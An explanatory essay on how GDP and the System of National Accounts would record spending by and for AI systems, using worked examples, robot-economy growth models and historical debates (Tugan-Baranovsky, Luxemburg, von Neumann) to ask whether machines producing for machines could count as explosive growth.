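# Counting output produced for and consumed by AI systems in measures of growth

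## What does GDP count, and when is growth called explosive?

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of all goods and services that an economy produces for final use in a period, usually a quarter or a year. Countries compile it according to the System of National Accounts (SNA), an international standard that the UN Statistics Division publishes and last revised in 2025. The United Nations describes GDP as "the most frequently quoted indicator of economic performance" in a draft of the revised standard's opening chapter.

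The phrase "for final use" excludes whatever producers use up along the way. A loaf that a family eats is in GDP, while the flour the baker bought counts only through the price of the loaf. This distinction is harder to draw for AI systems. A data centre may use electricity so that one AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision, can do work for another. Generating the power and selling the computing are both production, but no person has consumed anything yet, and it is unclear whether the economy has gained an output or only incurred a cost. If such work became a large part of the economy, measured growth would depend on the answer.

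### Three routes to one total

Statisticians can reach GDP from three sides. On the production side they add up value added, which is what a producer's output is worth minus its intermediate consumption, the goods and services it used up within the period in producing something else. On the income side they add up what production pays out, mainly wages and profits, plus taxes on production minus subsidies. On the expenditure side they add up spending on final uses:

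- final consumption, meaning goods and services that meet the needs or wants of households or the community
- investment, meaning spending on assets that serve production for more than a year, such as chips, buildings and software, plus changes in inventories
- exports minus imports

Statistical offices build supply and use tables to link production and expenditure. Each row divides a product between intermediate and final use (van de Ven 2022).

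In this example, a small economy has no foreign trade and no taxes. A power company, which buys nothing, sells 20 of electricity to a data centre. The data centre sells 50 of computing to an AI firm. The AI firm sells 60 of services to a bakery and 20 to households, and the bakery sells 200 of bread to households. The split between wages and profits below is arbitrary.

| Producer | Sales | Purchased inputs | Value added | Wages | Profits |
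|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power company | 20 | 0 | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| Data centre | 50 | 20 | 30 | 4 | 26 |
| AI firm | 80 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Bakery | 200 | 60 | 140 | 100 | 40 |
| Total | 350 | 130 | 220 | 129 | 91 |

Households spend 200 on bread and 20 on AI services, for a total of 220. Value added is also 220, as is the sum of wages and profits. The firms' sales total 350 because they include 130 of purchases from one another. A total that included those purchases would count much of the electricity four times, once as electricity and again in the prices of computing, AI services and bread.

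Total sales also have the defect of depending on how companies are organised. If the data centre and the AI firm merged, the sale of 50 between them would vanish and total sales would drop to 300, although every machine did the same work as before. Value added would not change, because the merged firm would sell 80, buy 20 of electricity and add 60, the same as the two firms combined.

The same arithmetic applies when one agent serves another. Suppose the AI firm pays a second AI firm 15 for agents that help its own agents with the bakery's orders. Total sales rise to 365. The second firm adds 15 of value, the first firm now adds 15 instead of 30, and GDP stays at 220 as long as the bakery and the households pay what they paid before. Ordinary accounting therefore treats what one agent buys from another as a cost. Such a purchase could add to GDP directly only if statisticians classed it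 as a final use, which in an economy without exports means investment or final consumption.

### Gross and net, nominal and real

Investment is the easier of the two to reach. Let the data centre also buy 30 of chips from a chipmaker that needs no inputs. GDP rises from 220 to 250. Had the data centre spent the same 30 on extra electricity and sold no more computing, GDP would have stayed at 220, with 30 more value added at the power company and 30 less at the data centre. Both purchases feed the same machines. The difference is that the electricity is gone by the end of the year and the chips are still there. To subtract their whole price at once would charge a single year for equipment that works for several, and would hide the fact that the economy ends the year owning more than it did at the start. (Some AI spending, such as the cost of training a model, needs more detailed SNA rules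 to sort.)

Chips wear out or go out of date, and GDP does not subtract the value they lose. Net domestic product (NDP) is GDP minus depreciation, the value of capital worn out or made obsolete in the period. If the chips last three years and lose value evenly, depreciation is 10 a year and NDP in the first year is 240. If the data centre then settles into buying 10 of chips every year, just enough to replace the ones it retires, GDP is 230 a year and NDP is 220, the same as before there were any chips. The shorter the hardware's life, the more of gross output goes to replacing it, so the choice between GDP and NDP matters more for an economy full of AI chips than for one full of longer-lived equipment such as bread ovens.

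The 2025 SNA widens this gap a little. Singh (2025) explains that the new standard records the depletion of natural resources as a cost of production, like depreciation. The 2008 version recorded it under "other changes" in the volume of assets, outside production. If the power company ran down its own gas field by 4 to make its electricity, GDP would be the same under both standards, but NDP would be 4 lower under the 2025 one.

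All these figures are nominal, which means they are measured at current prices. If the price of bread rose by a tenth and the bakery sold the same number of loaves, nominal GDP would rise from 220 to 240, but nobody would have more to eat. To calculate real GDP, statisticians use a deflator, a price index that converts spending at current prices into a measure of quantity.

With AI, the correction often has to raise measured growth instead of lowering it. Suppose households still pay 20 for AI services but get twice as much for it. Nominal GDP stays at 220. At the old prices, households now consume 40 of AI services and 200 of bread, so real GDP is 240 and has grown by 9%. If statisticians miss the improvement, they will report no growth. Even if they measure it fully, doubling AI output raises real GDP by only 9%, because growth is weighted by spending and households spend only an eleventh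 of their money on AI. Weights based on other buyers' spending could give a different growth rate.

### The 30% threshold

Growth is usually called explosive when gross world product (GWP), which is GDP for the whole world, grows by more than 30% a year. This threshold comes from Tom Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. His shorter post, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), compares this with growth since 1900, which has averaged about 3% a year, doubling the world economy every 20 to 30 years. At 30% a year, the economy would double in a little over two and a half years. After ten years it would be almost 14 times its starting size, compared with about a third larger at 3%.

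Economic theory does not single out 30% annual growth as a threshold. Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra had described transformative AI as AI that pushes world growth to roughly 20–30% a year, about ten times the current pace, and Davidson asked whether economics gave any reason to rule that out. For his probability estimates, he uses a stricter definition, in which output per person must grow by more than 30% a year for over ten years. Using output per person makes little difference when population grows slowly and only humans are counted, but including AI systems in the denominator would change the result enormously.

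Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, keep the 30% threshold but define it more precisely. A year qualifies if real GWP exceeds 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. This excludes mere recoveries. If a disaster cut world output from 100 to 70 and output then recovered to 95, growth would be 36%, but the year would not count because output would have to exceed 130. They also specify that the figures must come from statistical agencies working under conditions at least as good as those in today's leading economies, with new products included and frequent enough sampling.

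Neither definition specifies who has to consume the output. Davidson's glossary describes GWP as the total amount of stuff produced in the world, weighted by price. Taken literally, that would include intermediate goods and bring the bakery economy's total to 350, though he plainly means ordinary GDP. People do figure in one of his reasons for thinking 30% growth is feasible, which is that individuals can get used to their wealth rising by 30% a year and still want more. But the definition does not depend on that reason.

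Erdil and Besiroglu address the issue more directly. In one of their models, growth comes from adding AI workers without any advance in technology, and they concede that the argument changes if AI consumption does not count towards GWP. Growth would then require each human to consume far more, and improving what each person consumes may be harder than increasing the number of consumers. They think this difficulty is serious mainly if AI fails to speed up research. But they argue that even without new technology, raising a country's average living standards to those of its richest residents would multiply its GDP many times over.

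Later they suggest that if AIs can own property and make consumption decisions, GWP would reflect the AIs' preferences as well, but they do not work through the accounting. Their definition leaves measurement to statistical agencies, which follow the SNA, so an AI's purchases would count as consumption only if the SNA's rules allowed it.

Their model also separates investment from running costs differently from the national accounts. It counts both the computing hardware and the electricity for new AI workers as investment. They roughly estimate that a $30,000 chip uses $30,000 of energy over three years, so about half of what the model treats as investment in AI workers would be intermediate consumption in the national accounts, which GDP excludes. If spending on electricity is a constant share of the model's output, measured GDP is a constant fraction of that output and grows just as fast.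 While the share is rising, measured GDP would grow more slowly than output in the model.

For the world as a whole, exports and imports cancel, so GWP is final consumption plus investment. A definition of explosive growth that doesn't specify who consumes the output can therefore be met through investment alone. For example, a world might spend 75 on consumption and 25 on investment. If consumption grew by 3%, to just over 77, while investment more than doubled, to about 53, output would reach 130. One more year like that would be explosive growth by either definition, though people would have consumed hardly more than in an ordinary year.

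Some readers of this literature doubt that such growth could last long. In *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), the Foundation for American Innovation insists that humans are the ultimate consumers in any growth model, and asks whether lumber adds to GDP if nobody is there to buy it. In GDP accounting it does, at least at first, because lumber that a firm has cut but not sold counts as investment in inventories. The economic point is harder to dismiss. The foundation argues that if the owners of capital spent all their income on more capital, production would outrun consumption, profits would collapse, and the result would resemble China's empty cities. This prediction concerns whether investment-led growth can last, and doesn't settle what to call the growth while it does.

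In *Comments on GWP Growth*, a review of a draft of Davidson's report, the economist Anton Korinek asked "growth in what?" He pointed out that GDP is defined from a human point of view. Final goods are things people consume, or capital goods, such as server farms, that will produce things for people. Most of what an AI running on those servers uses, such as energy and maintenance, is an intermediate good and adds nothing to human GDP. Real human GDP could even fall if AI systems bid up the price of energy that people need. One of Korinek's central scenarios was an AI take-off during which human GDP more or less stagnates.

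Korinek pictured two islands that trade with each other. Humans live on one and sell oil, with technology that barely improves. AIs live on the other and sell services, with technology that doubles every year. Human GDP grows slowly because the services are a small part of what humans buy and the oil they use themselves keeps rising in price. The AIs' GDP, measured in their own accounts, almost doubles every year. Korinek thought this could continue indefinitely. Davidson calls the idea an "intriguing possibility" in a note to the published report but does not change his definition.

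Whether Korinek's world is growing explosively depends on two decisions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether to classify what the machines use as an input, an investment or consumption in its own right, which determines the growth rate that the statistics report. The second is whether to call growth of that size explosive when people get little from it. An economist could consistently count every chip and server farm as investment, accept a measured 30%, and still not call the growth explosive. Another could leave the AIs' electricity out of GDP, report 3%, and consistently say that something explosive was happening on the other island.

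## How do national accounts record what AI systems use today?

The SNA already classifies nearly everything AI systems use today as an input, an investment or final consumption. Only households, governments and non-profit institutions serving households, such as charities and churches, can have final consumption. Anything an ordinary company buys is therefore either an input (intermediate consumption) or an investment. AI systems cannot be consumers under these rules, so statisticians assign what AI systems use to the person or organisation that pays for it.

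The United Nations' *System of National Accounts 2025* keeps the basic framework of the 2008 edition and leaves its rule on consumption by corporations, which predates AI agents, almost unchanged. *Use of income accounts*, a UN Statistics Division draft of the chapter on consumption, states that corporations "do not have final consumption expenditure". When they buy electricity or food, they either use it up in production or give it to their employees as pay in kind. A chatbot that a company buys for its staff to use at work is therefore an input. If the company gives them one to use at home, it has in effect raised their wages, and the subscription counts as household consumption.

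The 2025 revision makes one exception, for the central bank. Singh explains that statisticians will treat everything a central bank produces as a service to the whole of society, value it at cost, and record that cost as the central bank's own final consumption. The UN Statistics Division kept the exception after consultation. Statisticians already treat governments similarly, because most of what governments provide has no market price.

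Under this exception, the same use of AI can raise GDP when a central bank pays for it but not when a commercial bank does. Suppose a commercial bank spends 10 on model calls, which are requests to an AI model that the supplier bills by use. The calls are an input, so if the bank's own sales do not change, neither does GDP. If a central bank spends 10 on the same calls, GDP rises by 10 because the accounts value its output at what it costs to produce. The accounts treat the public as consuming whatever the central bank does, while a commercial bank's customers consume only what they pay for.

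### Seven purchases

| Purchase | Who bears the cost | Entry in the accounts |
|---|---|---|
| A household's AI agent orders groceries | Household | Final consumption |
| A household subscribes to a chatbot | Household | Final consumption |
| A bank's agent buys model calls | Bank | Intermediate consumption |
| An AI laboratory buys power for inference (running a finished model for users) | Laboratory | Intermediate consumption |
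| The laboratory buys chips for a data centre | Laboratory | Investment |
| The laboratory rents computing to train a model | Laboratory | Part of the cost of a new asset, which counts as investment |
| An AI-run shop restocks | The shop's owner | Investment in inventories, until the goods sell |

National accounts record a purchase according to who bears its cost and what it is for, regardless of whether a person or a program placed the order.

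In the first row, the household would be the buyer even if one of its children had done the shopping. The UN Statistics Division does not treat family members as separate units, because they often pool their income and decide together how to spend it. There is even less reason to treat an agent as a separate unit. If the family pays a company for the agent, that fee is final consumption too, while the computing the company buys to run the agent is intermediate consumption.

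If a family ran a free AI model on its own computer to plan meals and sort out bills, the computer and electricity would count as final consumption, but the model's work would not appear in the accounts. The System of National Accounts (SNA) leaves out most services that households produce for themselves, according to the production chapter of the UK Statistics Authority's *System of National Accounts 2025 full chapters* (2024), a set of drafts sent to a British advisory committee.

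The same buyer's purchase can also be recorded differently depending on its purpose. A freelance translator's chatbot subscription is consumption if she uses it to write birthday speeches, but an input to her business if she uses it to translate contracts for clients.

Suppose the shop buys snacks for 10 from a supplier that needs no inputs. By the end of the year, it has sold some of them to households for 9, having paid 6 for them. Household consumption is 9 and the unsold snacks count as inventory investment of 4, so GDP is 13. The supplier added 10 of value and the shop added 3. An AI manager that ordered far too many snacks would raise that year's investment, just as a human manager would by doing the same.

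### Free chatbots

Most people who use a chatbot do not pay for it. *Making AI Count* (Coyle and Poquiz, 2025) cites about 15.5 million subscribers to OpenAI's standard paid service and an estimated 400 million weekly users, so fewer than one user in 25 was paying. The other users' chatbot use does not appear explicitly in household consumption because they spend nothing on it.

The UN Statistics Division's *Digitalisation*, a draft of a new chapter for the 2025 SNA, takes the view that GDP still includes the cost of free services indirectly. The price of a premium version includes a mark-up that covers the free version. When advertising funds a service, the prices of the advertised products include the cost of that service. The accounts may therefore misstate the kind of output a company produces without understating the amount.

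This argument assumes that the company's revenue at least covers its operating costs. Suppose an AI laboratory buys 30 of computing, uses 10 to serve subscribers who pay 20 in total, and uses the other 20 to serve people who pay nothing. It covers the resulting loss of 10 with investors' money. The cloud company adds 30 of value (if it buys no inputs) and the laboratory adds minus 10. GDP is therefore 20, which is what the subscribers paid, and the free users' computing adds nothing to it.

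Coyle and Poquiz list several possible remedies, including asking people in surveys what the service is worth to them and using the price of the paid version as a stand-in. Another is to record the cost of providing the free service as final consumption, which would raise GDP in the example from 20 to 40. The rule about companies would still apply, since the added consumers would all be people.

### Training as investment

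Suppose a laboratory pays a cloud company 40 for computing and its own researchers 60 to train a model. It keeps the model and charges customers to use it. Statisticians treat the model as an asset the laboratory made for its own use, and they value it at cost because it has no sale price. Ignoring the laboratory's own equipment and any mark-up, that value is 100, which they record as investment. On the production side, the cloud company's value added is 40, assuming it buys no inputs, and the laboratory's is 60, the value of the model minus the computing, so GDP rises by 100.

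Strictly, the rented computing is still intermediate consumption. It counts toward GDP because it is part of the value of an asset that lasts beyond the year. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, by the Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), counts it directly as investment, which gives the same GDP total. In one of the paper's hypothetical examples, OpenAI trains a model on Amazon's cloud, and this is classed as research and development (R&D) if OpenAI records it that way in its books.

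National accounts count the electricity a data centre uses to train a model as part of the model's value. If the data centre uses the same amount of electricity for inference, it counts only through the price of whatever final product it helps to make.

Much of a laboratory's computing goes to experiments. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a paper by Federal Reserve staff, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) describe research as often consisting of many small experimental runs, with the successful methods used in the final large run. R&D counts as investment, so these experimental runs can count too. A laboratory that has not yet served a customer may therefore be adding a good deal to GDP.

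National accounts count a product as an asset if producers use it for more than a year. On a strict reading, a model that its maker expected to retire after eight months would not qualify. The UN draft notes that some AI programs may last longer than other software because they improve with use. It also treats training data as separate from the model if the data could serve other purposes. Otherwise, the data may be included in the model's cost.

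Coyle and Poquiz argue that valuing assets at cost fails for software, designs and films that AI can produce for almost nothing. Suppose a bank pays programmers 100 to write a payments system, which counts as 100 of investment. A year later, its AI agents write an equally good system using model calls that cost 10. Investment is now 10, and nominal GDP is 90 lower unless the programmers find other work. Real investment would stay at its old level if the deflator reflected the fall in the price of software, but a deflator based on programmers' earnings would not reflect it.

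### What the 2025 revision changes

The revision renames the software category "Computer Software, including Artificial Intelligence Systems", and the UN Statistics Division encourages countries to report AI separately within it. After consultation, the Division proposed adding mentions of generative AI and AI computing services to the chapter. The new label should make investment in AI easier to see, but it does not by itself raise GDP, because long-lived software already counted as investment. It also does not cover the model calls that a bank buys from day to day, which are a service.

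The treatment of data is a bigger change. The new standard counts digital information that a company records and organises for use in production as an asset, generally valued at the cost of producing it. According to the UN Statistics Division, only a handful of the revisions affect GDP, and data and marketing assets may matter most among the new kinds of asset. In *Toward Economics Statistics On*, the US Bureau of Economic Analysis gives experimental estimates for data and databases that companies produce for themselves. Counting them as investment raises measured US growth by 0.07 percentage points a year between 2002 and 2024. That compounds to about 1.5% over 22 years, which is noticeable in a national total but tiny next to a threshold of 30% a year.

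Some data is out of date within weeks. The UN draft recommends treating such data as intermediate consumption where feasible, though it allows countries to count it as investment and assume a short life. The draft acknowledges that counting it as investment overstates gross value added. In Singh's later summary, all data that companies produce for themselves counts as investment.

Net measures correct much of this, and the revision gives them more weight. According to the draft chapter on production, value added "ought to be measured net" because depreciation is a cost of production. Gross measures remain in use because depreciation is hard to estimate and people are used to them. A 2024 report from the UN Statistics Division names growth in net domestic product (NDP) as the conceptually preferred measure of economic growth, for use alongside GDP.

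The type of contract a company uses for AI software can affect GDP. If a bank pays 1 a month for an AI program with no long-term licence, it buys services worth 12 over the year, all counted as intermediate consumption. If it instead pays 12 each January for a licence that renews automatically, the licence counts as an asset under the draft. Investment and GDP are then 12 higher, though the bank runs the same program and the seller earns the same money. The licence loses all its value by December, so depreciation is also 12 and NDP is the same under both contracts. A general switch to annual licences could raise GDP without anyone using more AI, while NDP would hardly change.

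### Firms that AI runs

In 2025 Anthropic had its model Claude run a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month, choosing stock and setting prices. The shop lost money, but Claude could not own anything, so the snacks and the losses belonged to the companies behind the experiment. National accountants would have had no difficulty recording the shop's activity under those companies.

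The SNA defines production as an activity that an institutional unit controls and takes responsibility for. That unit must own the resulting goods or be entitled to payment for the services. The definition does not require a person to make the daily decisions, so an AI-run firm with a legal owner is a producer like any other. Its purchases are inputs or investment, and its profits belong to the firm until it pays them out. The accounts classify firms by industry and by sector, and neither classification shows whether an AI system runs the firm, so an increase in AI-run firms would not change the headings.

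Ownership may not always be so clear. In *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), Blycha, Myint and colleagues describe a "legal attribution gap", in which current technical protocols can establish that an agent exists and has permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it or who has rights to what it produces. They argue that without new legal and technical infrastructure, neither the harm nor the value from AI agents flows to a clearly identifiable legal person.

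AI agents that nobody owned, trading computing with one another, would be awkward for a system that classifies purchases by buyer. The draft SNA excludes from production purely natural processes without human involvement or direction, such as the unmanaged growth of fish stocks in international waters. Fish farming counts as production because somebody runs the farm. On that wording, the output of unowned agents might be excluded too. In practice, though, money usually ends up in somebody's account, and a statistician who could trace it would probably treat the account holder as the producer.

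### How large the spending is

Carpinelli and colleagues put capital spending by large technology companies at $245 billion in 2024 and more than $275 billion in the first three quarters of 2025, much of it on data centres. The boom continued into 2026. In an analysis they mostly completed that June, Carollo and colleagues report that investment in data centres has climbed sharply and will probably rise further. They also find that some inputs, such as memory chips, have become more expensive, which explains part of the increase in spending.

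All of this counts as investment, but much less of it adds to US GDP growth, because the United States imports much of the hardware. An imported server adds to investment and subtracts the same amount through imports. Before this correction, technology investment contributed more than a percentage point to annualised US growth in the first quarter of 2025. After it, Carpinelli and colleagues find that technology investment contributed about 0.3 points in the first quarter, 0.6 in the second and 0.2 in the third. That averages around a fifth of growth over the nine months, far less than headlines suggested. The economist Jason Furman had calculated that information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of the increase in demand in the first half of the year. The correction for imports does not apply to world output.

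Carpinelli and colleagues warn that statisticians may misclassify servers with AI chips as intermediate inputs rather than investment, which would exclude them from GDP.

AI companies' sales have grown quickly too. According to Carollo and colleagues, firms that produce AI models now account for a "noticeable fraction" of the software industry's gross output. But gross output includes the cost of inputs, so a laboratory that spends most of its revenue on rented computing adds much less to GDP than its gross output.

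### Who ends up using AI services?

Carpinelli and colleagues use a diagram to show where the computing produced by data centres can go. Some goes straight to final use, as consumption, investment, government spending or exports. The rest is an input to AI services or to other goods and services. Some AI services also go to final users, while others go to industries such as car manufacturing, whose own products eventually reach final users.

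They know of no data on how much takes each route. They assume that a large share currently goes to final users, because firms outside the AI industry have only begun to adopt the technology. The UN Statistics Division takes nearly the opposite view of cloud computing in general. Its draft chapter describes cloud computing as mainly an input into producing other things, and it kept that sentence in a later version.

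Their forecast depends heavily on this assumption. They estimate that a rack of 72 AI chips costs about $4.5 million to install and $0.2 million a year to run, and rents for $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year. They conclude from figures like these that new data centres, if fully used, could soon add about as much to GDP each year as companies spend on building them. GDP rises by $6.6 million if an American laboratory rents the rack for that amount to train a model, but it does not change if an American bank rents the rack and sells no more than before.

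Slow adoption by banks and car makers is weak evidence for the assumption. Carollo and colleagues confirm that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, but households are not necessarily buying the rest. Carpinelli and colleagues themselves describe the typical customers for model calls as companies that build AI into software or automate their own work, and both kinds of company are buying inputs. Household subscriptions were small by comparison. If OpenAI's 15.5 million standard subscribers each paid $20 a month, they spent less than $4 billion a year. The three largest public clouds took in around $350 billion over four quarters, although most of that probably came from conventional services.

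Training and exports provide the better case for the assumption. Training can use a lot of computing, and it counts as investment. American exports of computer services, which include cloud computing, were running at $82 billion a year in late 2025. So the economists may be right about AI services in the United States while the UN is right about cloud computing in general. They also disagree partly over labels, since computing for training is an input that becomes part of an investment.

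However, exports do not in themselves raise world output. When a German manufacturer rents an American data centre, the computing is a final use for the United States and an intermediate input for Germany. Gross world product rises only if the manufacturer sells more final goods or adds to its assets. The intermediate share would also grow if laboratories used less of their computing for training and more for serving businesses.

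Coyle and Poquiz report that statistical agencies do not collect information on which AI services firms buy. Existing surveys usually combine these with other software services. Some AI is also added, without a separate price, to products that firms already had, such as Microsoft 365. In British surveys from 2023 and 2024, about a fifth of firms were using or testing AI, but such surveys typically do not record how much firms spent on it. Coyle and Poquiz recommend starting with administrative or transaction records of firms' purchases. Statisticians could use these to begin filling in the AI rows of the supply and use tables.

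## Would machines producing for machines raise GDP?

GDP grows if machines build new machines faster than old ones wear out, because the accounts count a new machine as investment whether or not it ever serves people. Machines that only use up one another's output within the year do not raise GDP, no matter how much they produce.

### A robot economy

Imagine an economy with 100 robots, which do all the work and need no other inputs. Each robot makes 0.5 units of goods a year, and a unit can go to people or become a new robot. A tenth of the robots wear out each year. People consume 10 units a year, however much the robots make.

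In the first year the robots make 50 units. People consume 10 and the other 40 become robots. Ten old ones wear out, so the economy starts its second year with 130 robots.

| Year | Robots | Output | New robots | Worn-out robots | Growth in output | Human share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 40 | 10 | | 20% |
| 2 | 130 | 65 | 55 | 13 | 30% | 15% |
| 3 | 172 | 86 | 76 | 17 | 32% | 12% |
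| 4 | 231 | 115 | 105 | 23 | 34% | 9% |
| 10 | 1,575 | 787 | 777 | 157 | 39% | 1% |

All of this output counts toward GDP, because every unit is either final consumption or investment. From the third year on, growth exceeds the 30% threshold for explosive growth, although people consume the same amount as at the start. NDP grows at the same rates, from 40 in the first year to 52 in the second and about 69 in the third.

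A general rule lies behind these numbers. Let A be what one robot makes in a year, s the share of output that becomes new robots (the saving rate), and d the share of robots that wear out. If there are K robots, they make AK units, of which sAK become robots, while dK robots wear out. The stock therefore grows at the rate

g = sA − d

In the first year, growth is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.1, or 30%. As the 10 units for people become a trivial share of output, s approaches 1 and growth approaches 0.5 − 0.1, or 40%. In a machine-only economy of the kind Korinek has described, s would be 1 from the start.

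People could also share in the growth. If they always consumed a fifth of output, s would stay at 0.8, and both output and human consumption would grow by 30% a year. If they consumed four-fifths, growth would be 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.1, which is zero.

Michał Kalecki (1968), in *The Marxian equations of reproduction and modern economics*, derives the same rule in a slightly different form. Growth equals net investment as a share of income, divided by the ratio of capital to output. In the first year of the robot economy, net investment is 30 out of an income of 50, or 0.6, and there are two robots for every unit of output, so growth is 0.6 / 2, again 30%.

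Each term in the rule involves a strong assumption. A constant A means that the millionth robot is as productive as the first and that a robot always takes one unit of output to build. The robots must therefore never run short of land, ore or energy, or encounter a job that only people can do. A constant d means that robots wear out at the same rate regardless of their age or how hard they work. A high s means that someone keeps choosing to build robots. Engineers could investigate the assumptions about A and d, but s depends on what the owners want.

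### When the machines wear out quickly

If 40% of the robots wear out each year, the 100 robots still make 50 units and people still consume 10, but the other 40 become robots that replace the worn-out ones, so growth is zero. GDP is 50 because all 40 replacements count as investment. NDP subtracts the 40 worn-out robots, so it is 10.

Suppose instead that the robots last indefinitely, provided their owners spend 40 units a year on repairs and electricity. The robots make as much as before, and people consume as much. But ordinary repairs and electricity count as intermediate consumption, so GDP is now 10, the same as NDP. GDP is five times as large in the first version only because the upkeep takes the form of new robots.

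The form of upkeep can affect growth rates too. Suppose engineers replace the first kind of robot with a faster, more fragile design that makes 0.7 units a year but wears out at 60% a year. Output rises to 70, replacing worn-out robots uses 60, and people still get 10. GDP has grown by 40% in one step, enough to count as explosive growth for a year, while NDP has not grown.

The one-year rule for assets creates a practical problem for counting AI chips in GDP. A chip counts as an investment if a company replaces it after thirteen months, but as an input if the company replaces it after eleven. Chips that last a few years count as investment, so GDP includes even spending that only maintains the existing stock of chips.

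AI chips probably depreciate at a rate near the top of the range for equipment. Equipment typically loses 10–20% of its value a year and structures lose 2–4%, according to the official US rates that Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, uses in *The AI industrial explosion part 1* (2026). He notes that much of this loss is obsolescence rather than physical wear.

Wear and obsolescence affect the growth rule differently. A worn-out robot makes nothing, while an obsolete chip may compute as well as ever but be worth little because newer chips do the same work more cheaply. Kalecki (1971), in *Selected Essays*, argues for counting obsolescence as depreciation, since old equipment can be of very little practical use long before anyone scraps it. If statisticians do so, a data centre could have more working chips every year while its net investment, at current prices, was close to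 zero. NDP corrects for the replacement of short-lived hardware, but it is a poor guide to how much computing the machines can do.

### Must there be a human buyer?

By the tenth year of the robot economy, people consume about 1% of what it makes. A commenter on Binder's post asked of an economy growing that fast, "who is buying a car every other day?" The Foundation for American Innovation's objection to explosive growth is based on the same worry.

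Marxist economists argued about machines producing for machines more than a century ago. Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky, who first set out his views in Russian in 1894, began with Marx's diagrams of an economy with two departments, one making producer goods such as machines and the other making consumer goods. He concluded from the arithmetic that all output could be sold as long as the industries grew in the right proportions. He reasoned that if a machine replaces a worker, demand for the worker's food falls, but demand for machines, fuel and lubricants rises to compensate, so total consumption could shrink while total demand grew.

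Tugan-Baranovsky took this to its limit in a passage that Bukharin (1925) quotes at length in *Imperialism and the Accumulation of Capital*. In it, a single worker keeps all the world's machines running. If the owners choose to consume little, the economy produces coal and iron to produce more coal and iron the next year, until the minerals run out. Tugan-Baranovsky conceded that this might sound like utter nonsense but insisted that it was true.

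In today's accounts, his economy could have rising GDP and falling consumption, as long as investment rose by more than consumption fell. The accounts would count the new mines and furnaces and any growth in stockpiles, but not the coal the furnaces burned.

His evidence was that mining and machine-building were growing faster than consumer industries in every industrial country. The German Marxist Karl Kautsky thought this proved little. A peasant household once grew flax and made its own linen, he pointed out, whereas hundreds of firms now helped make a single shirt, including those that made the rails and steam engines that carried the cotton to port. Producer goods had multiplied because making a shirt now involved more stages. Old industrial countries also specialised in making equipment for other countries, so their figures exaggerated the trend.

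In *The Accumulation of Capital* (1913), Rosa Luxemburg reports this reply and partly disagrees with it. She accepted that output of producer goods was growing faster than output of consumer goods wherever technology advanced, but she attributed this to rising productivity, since each worker used more equipment and materials. She expected the trend to be even stronger under socialism, where production would exist solely to meet human needs, so it could not be a sign that production had become independent of those needs.

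Bukharin objected more directly that producer goods are early stages in the making of consumer goods. If a country builds more machines, its textile mills will sooner or later turn out more linen, and somebody must buy it. Producing the extra fuel also takes more miners, who need food. If coal and iron served only to make more coal and iron, he wrote, the last worker might as well "spit at the ceiling all day long".

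Full automation removes the miners from this argument, because robots can dig the coal. More machines don't have to mean more linen either. In the robot economy, consumer goods stay at 10 units a year while everything else expands, so no linen piles up unsold. The remaining remark, about the ceiling, is a judgement about whether such production has any worth, not about whether it can happen or whether GDP would include it.

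Luxemburg mainly asked for whose sake the capitalists kept expanding. If they neither consumed the surplus nor had anyone else to sell it to, they would be building machines to build more machines, "to no purpose whatever". She thought this was an absurd picture of real capitalism. According to Kalecki, she concluded that long-run growth needed buyers outside the capitalist system, such as peasants, undeveloped countries and governments.

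### An economy with no final consumers

The mathematician John von Neumann showed that an economy with no final consumption can still be consistent. He first presented his growth model at Princeton in 1932, and it appeared in English as *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (1945). Each process in the model turns one bundle of goods into another over a fixed period. Workers' food is an input, like fuel, and owners reinvest everything beyond these necessities. A machine that has aged by one period counts as a different good from a new one, so the model needs no separate term for depreciation. Peskin (2019) observes in *Notes on Economic Growth and Price Equilibrium* that the model does not distinguish between producers and consumers.

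Von Neumann assumed unlimited supplies of labour and natural resources, and constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling all inputs doubles all outputs. He proved that some combination of processes and prices lets the whole economy expand at a steady rate. No process makes a profit beyond the interest on its inputs, and any good in surplus has a price of zero. The growth rate equals the interest rate.

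The robot economy without people is a von Neumann economy with a single good. Each year 100 robots become 140, of which 90 are survivors and 50 are new. The economy grows 40% a year, and the interest rate is also 40%, because nobody would lend 100 robots for a year in return for fewer than 140.

If the owners consume part of their profits, growth falls below the rate of interest. *Von Neumann System*, on the economics reference site HET Website, derives the rule that growth equals the interest rate times the share of profits that owners save. In the first year of the original example, profits after depreciation are 40 and people consume 10. If those people are the owners, they save 30, or three-quarters of profits, so growth is three-quarters of the 40% interest rate, or 30%.

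Treating all consumption as an input, as von Neumann did, can change measured growth. With human consumption fixed at 10, ordinary NDP rises 30% between the first and second years, from 40 to 52. If those 10 units were counted as an input, like fuel, net product would rise 40%, from 30 to 42. Both measures would grow by 30% if human consumption grew in step with the robots.

Von Neumann proved that prices can make sense even if goods never reach a human consumer. But he assumed that owners would behave in a particular way, and his proof does not show that they would.

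### How far production already feeds production

Input-output tables record what each industry buys from every other. Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and in 1945 his tables projected US steel requirements for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) combines the 2017 US tables, which cover about 400 industries, with von Neumann's method to estimate how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work.

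The calculation starts from the identity that an industry's output goes to other industries as inputs, replaces worn-out capital, adds new capital, or leaves production as consumption or net exports. Binder sets consumption and trade to zero, replaces human labour with robots and computing, and looks for the mix of industries that lets them all grow at the same rate, as fast as possible. That mix contains far more machinery and metal than the present economy. Most consumer goods drop out because no industry needs them as inputs.

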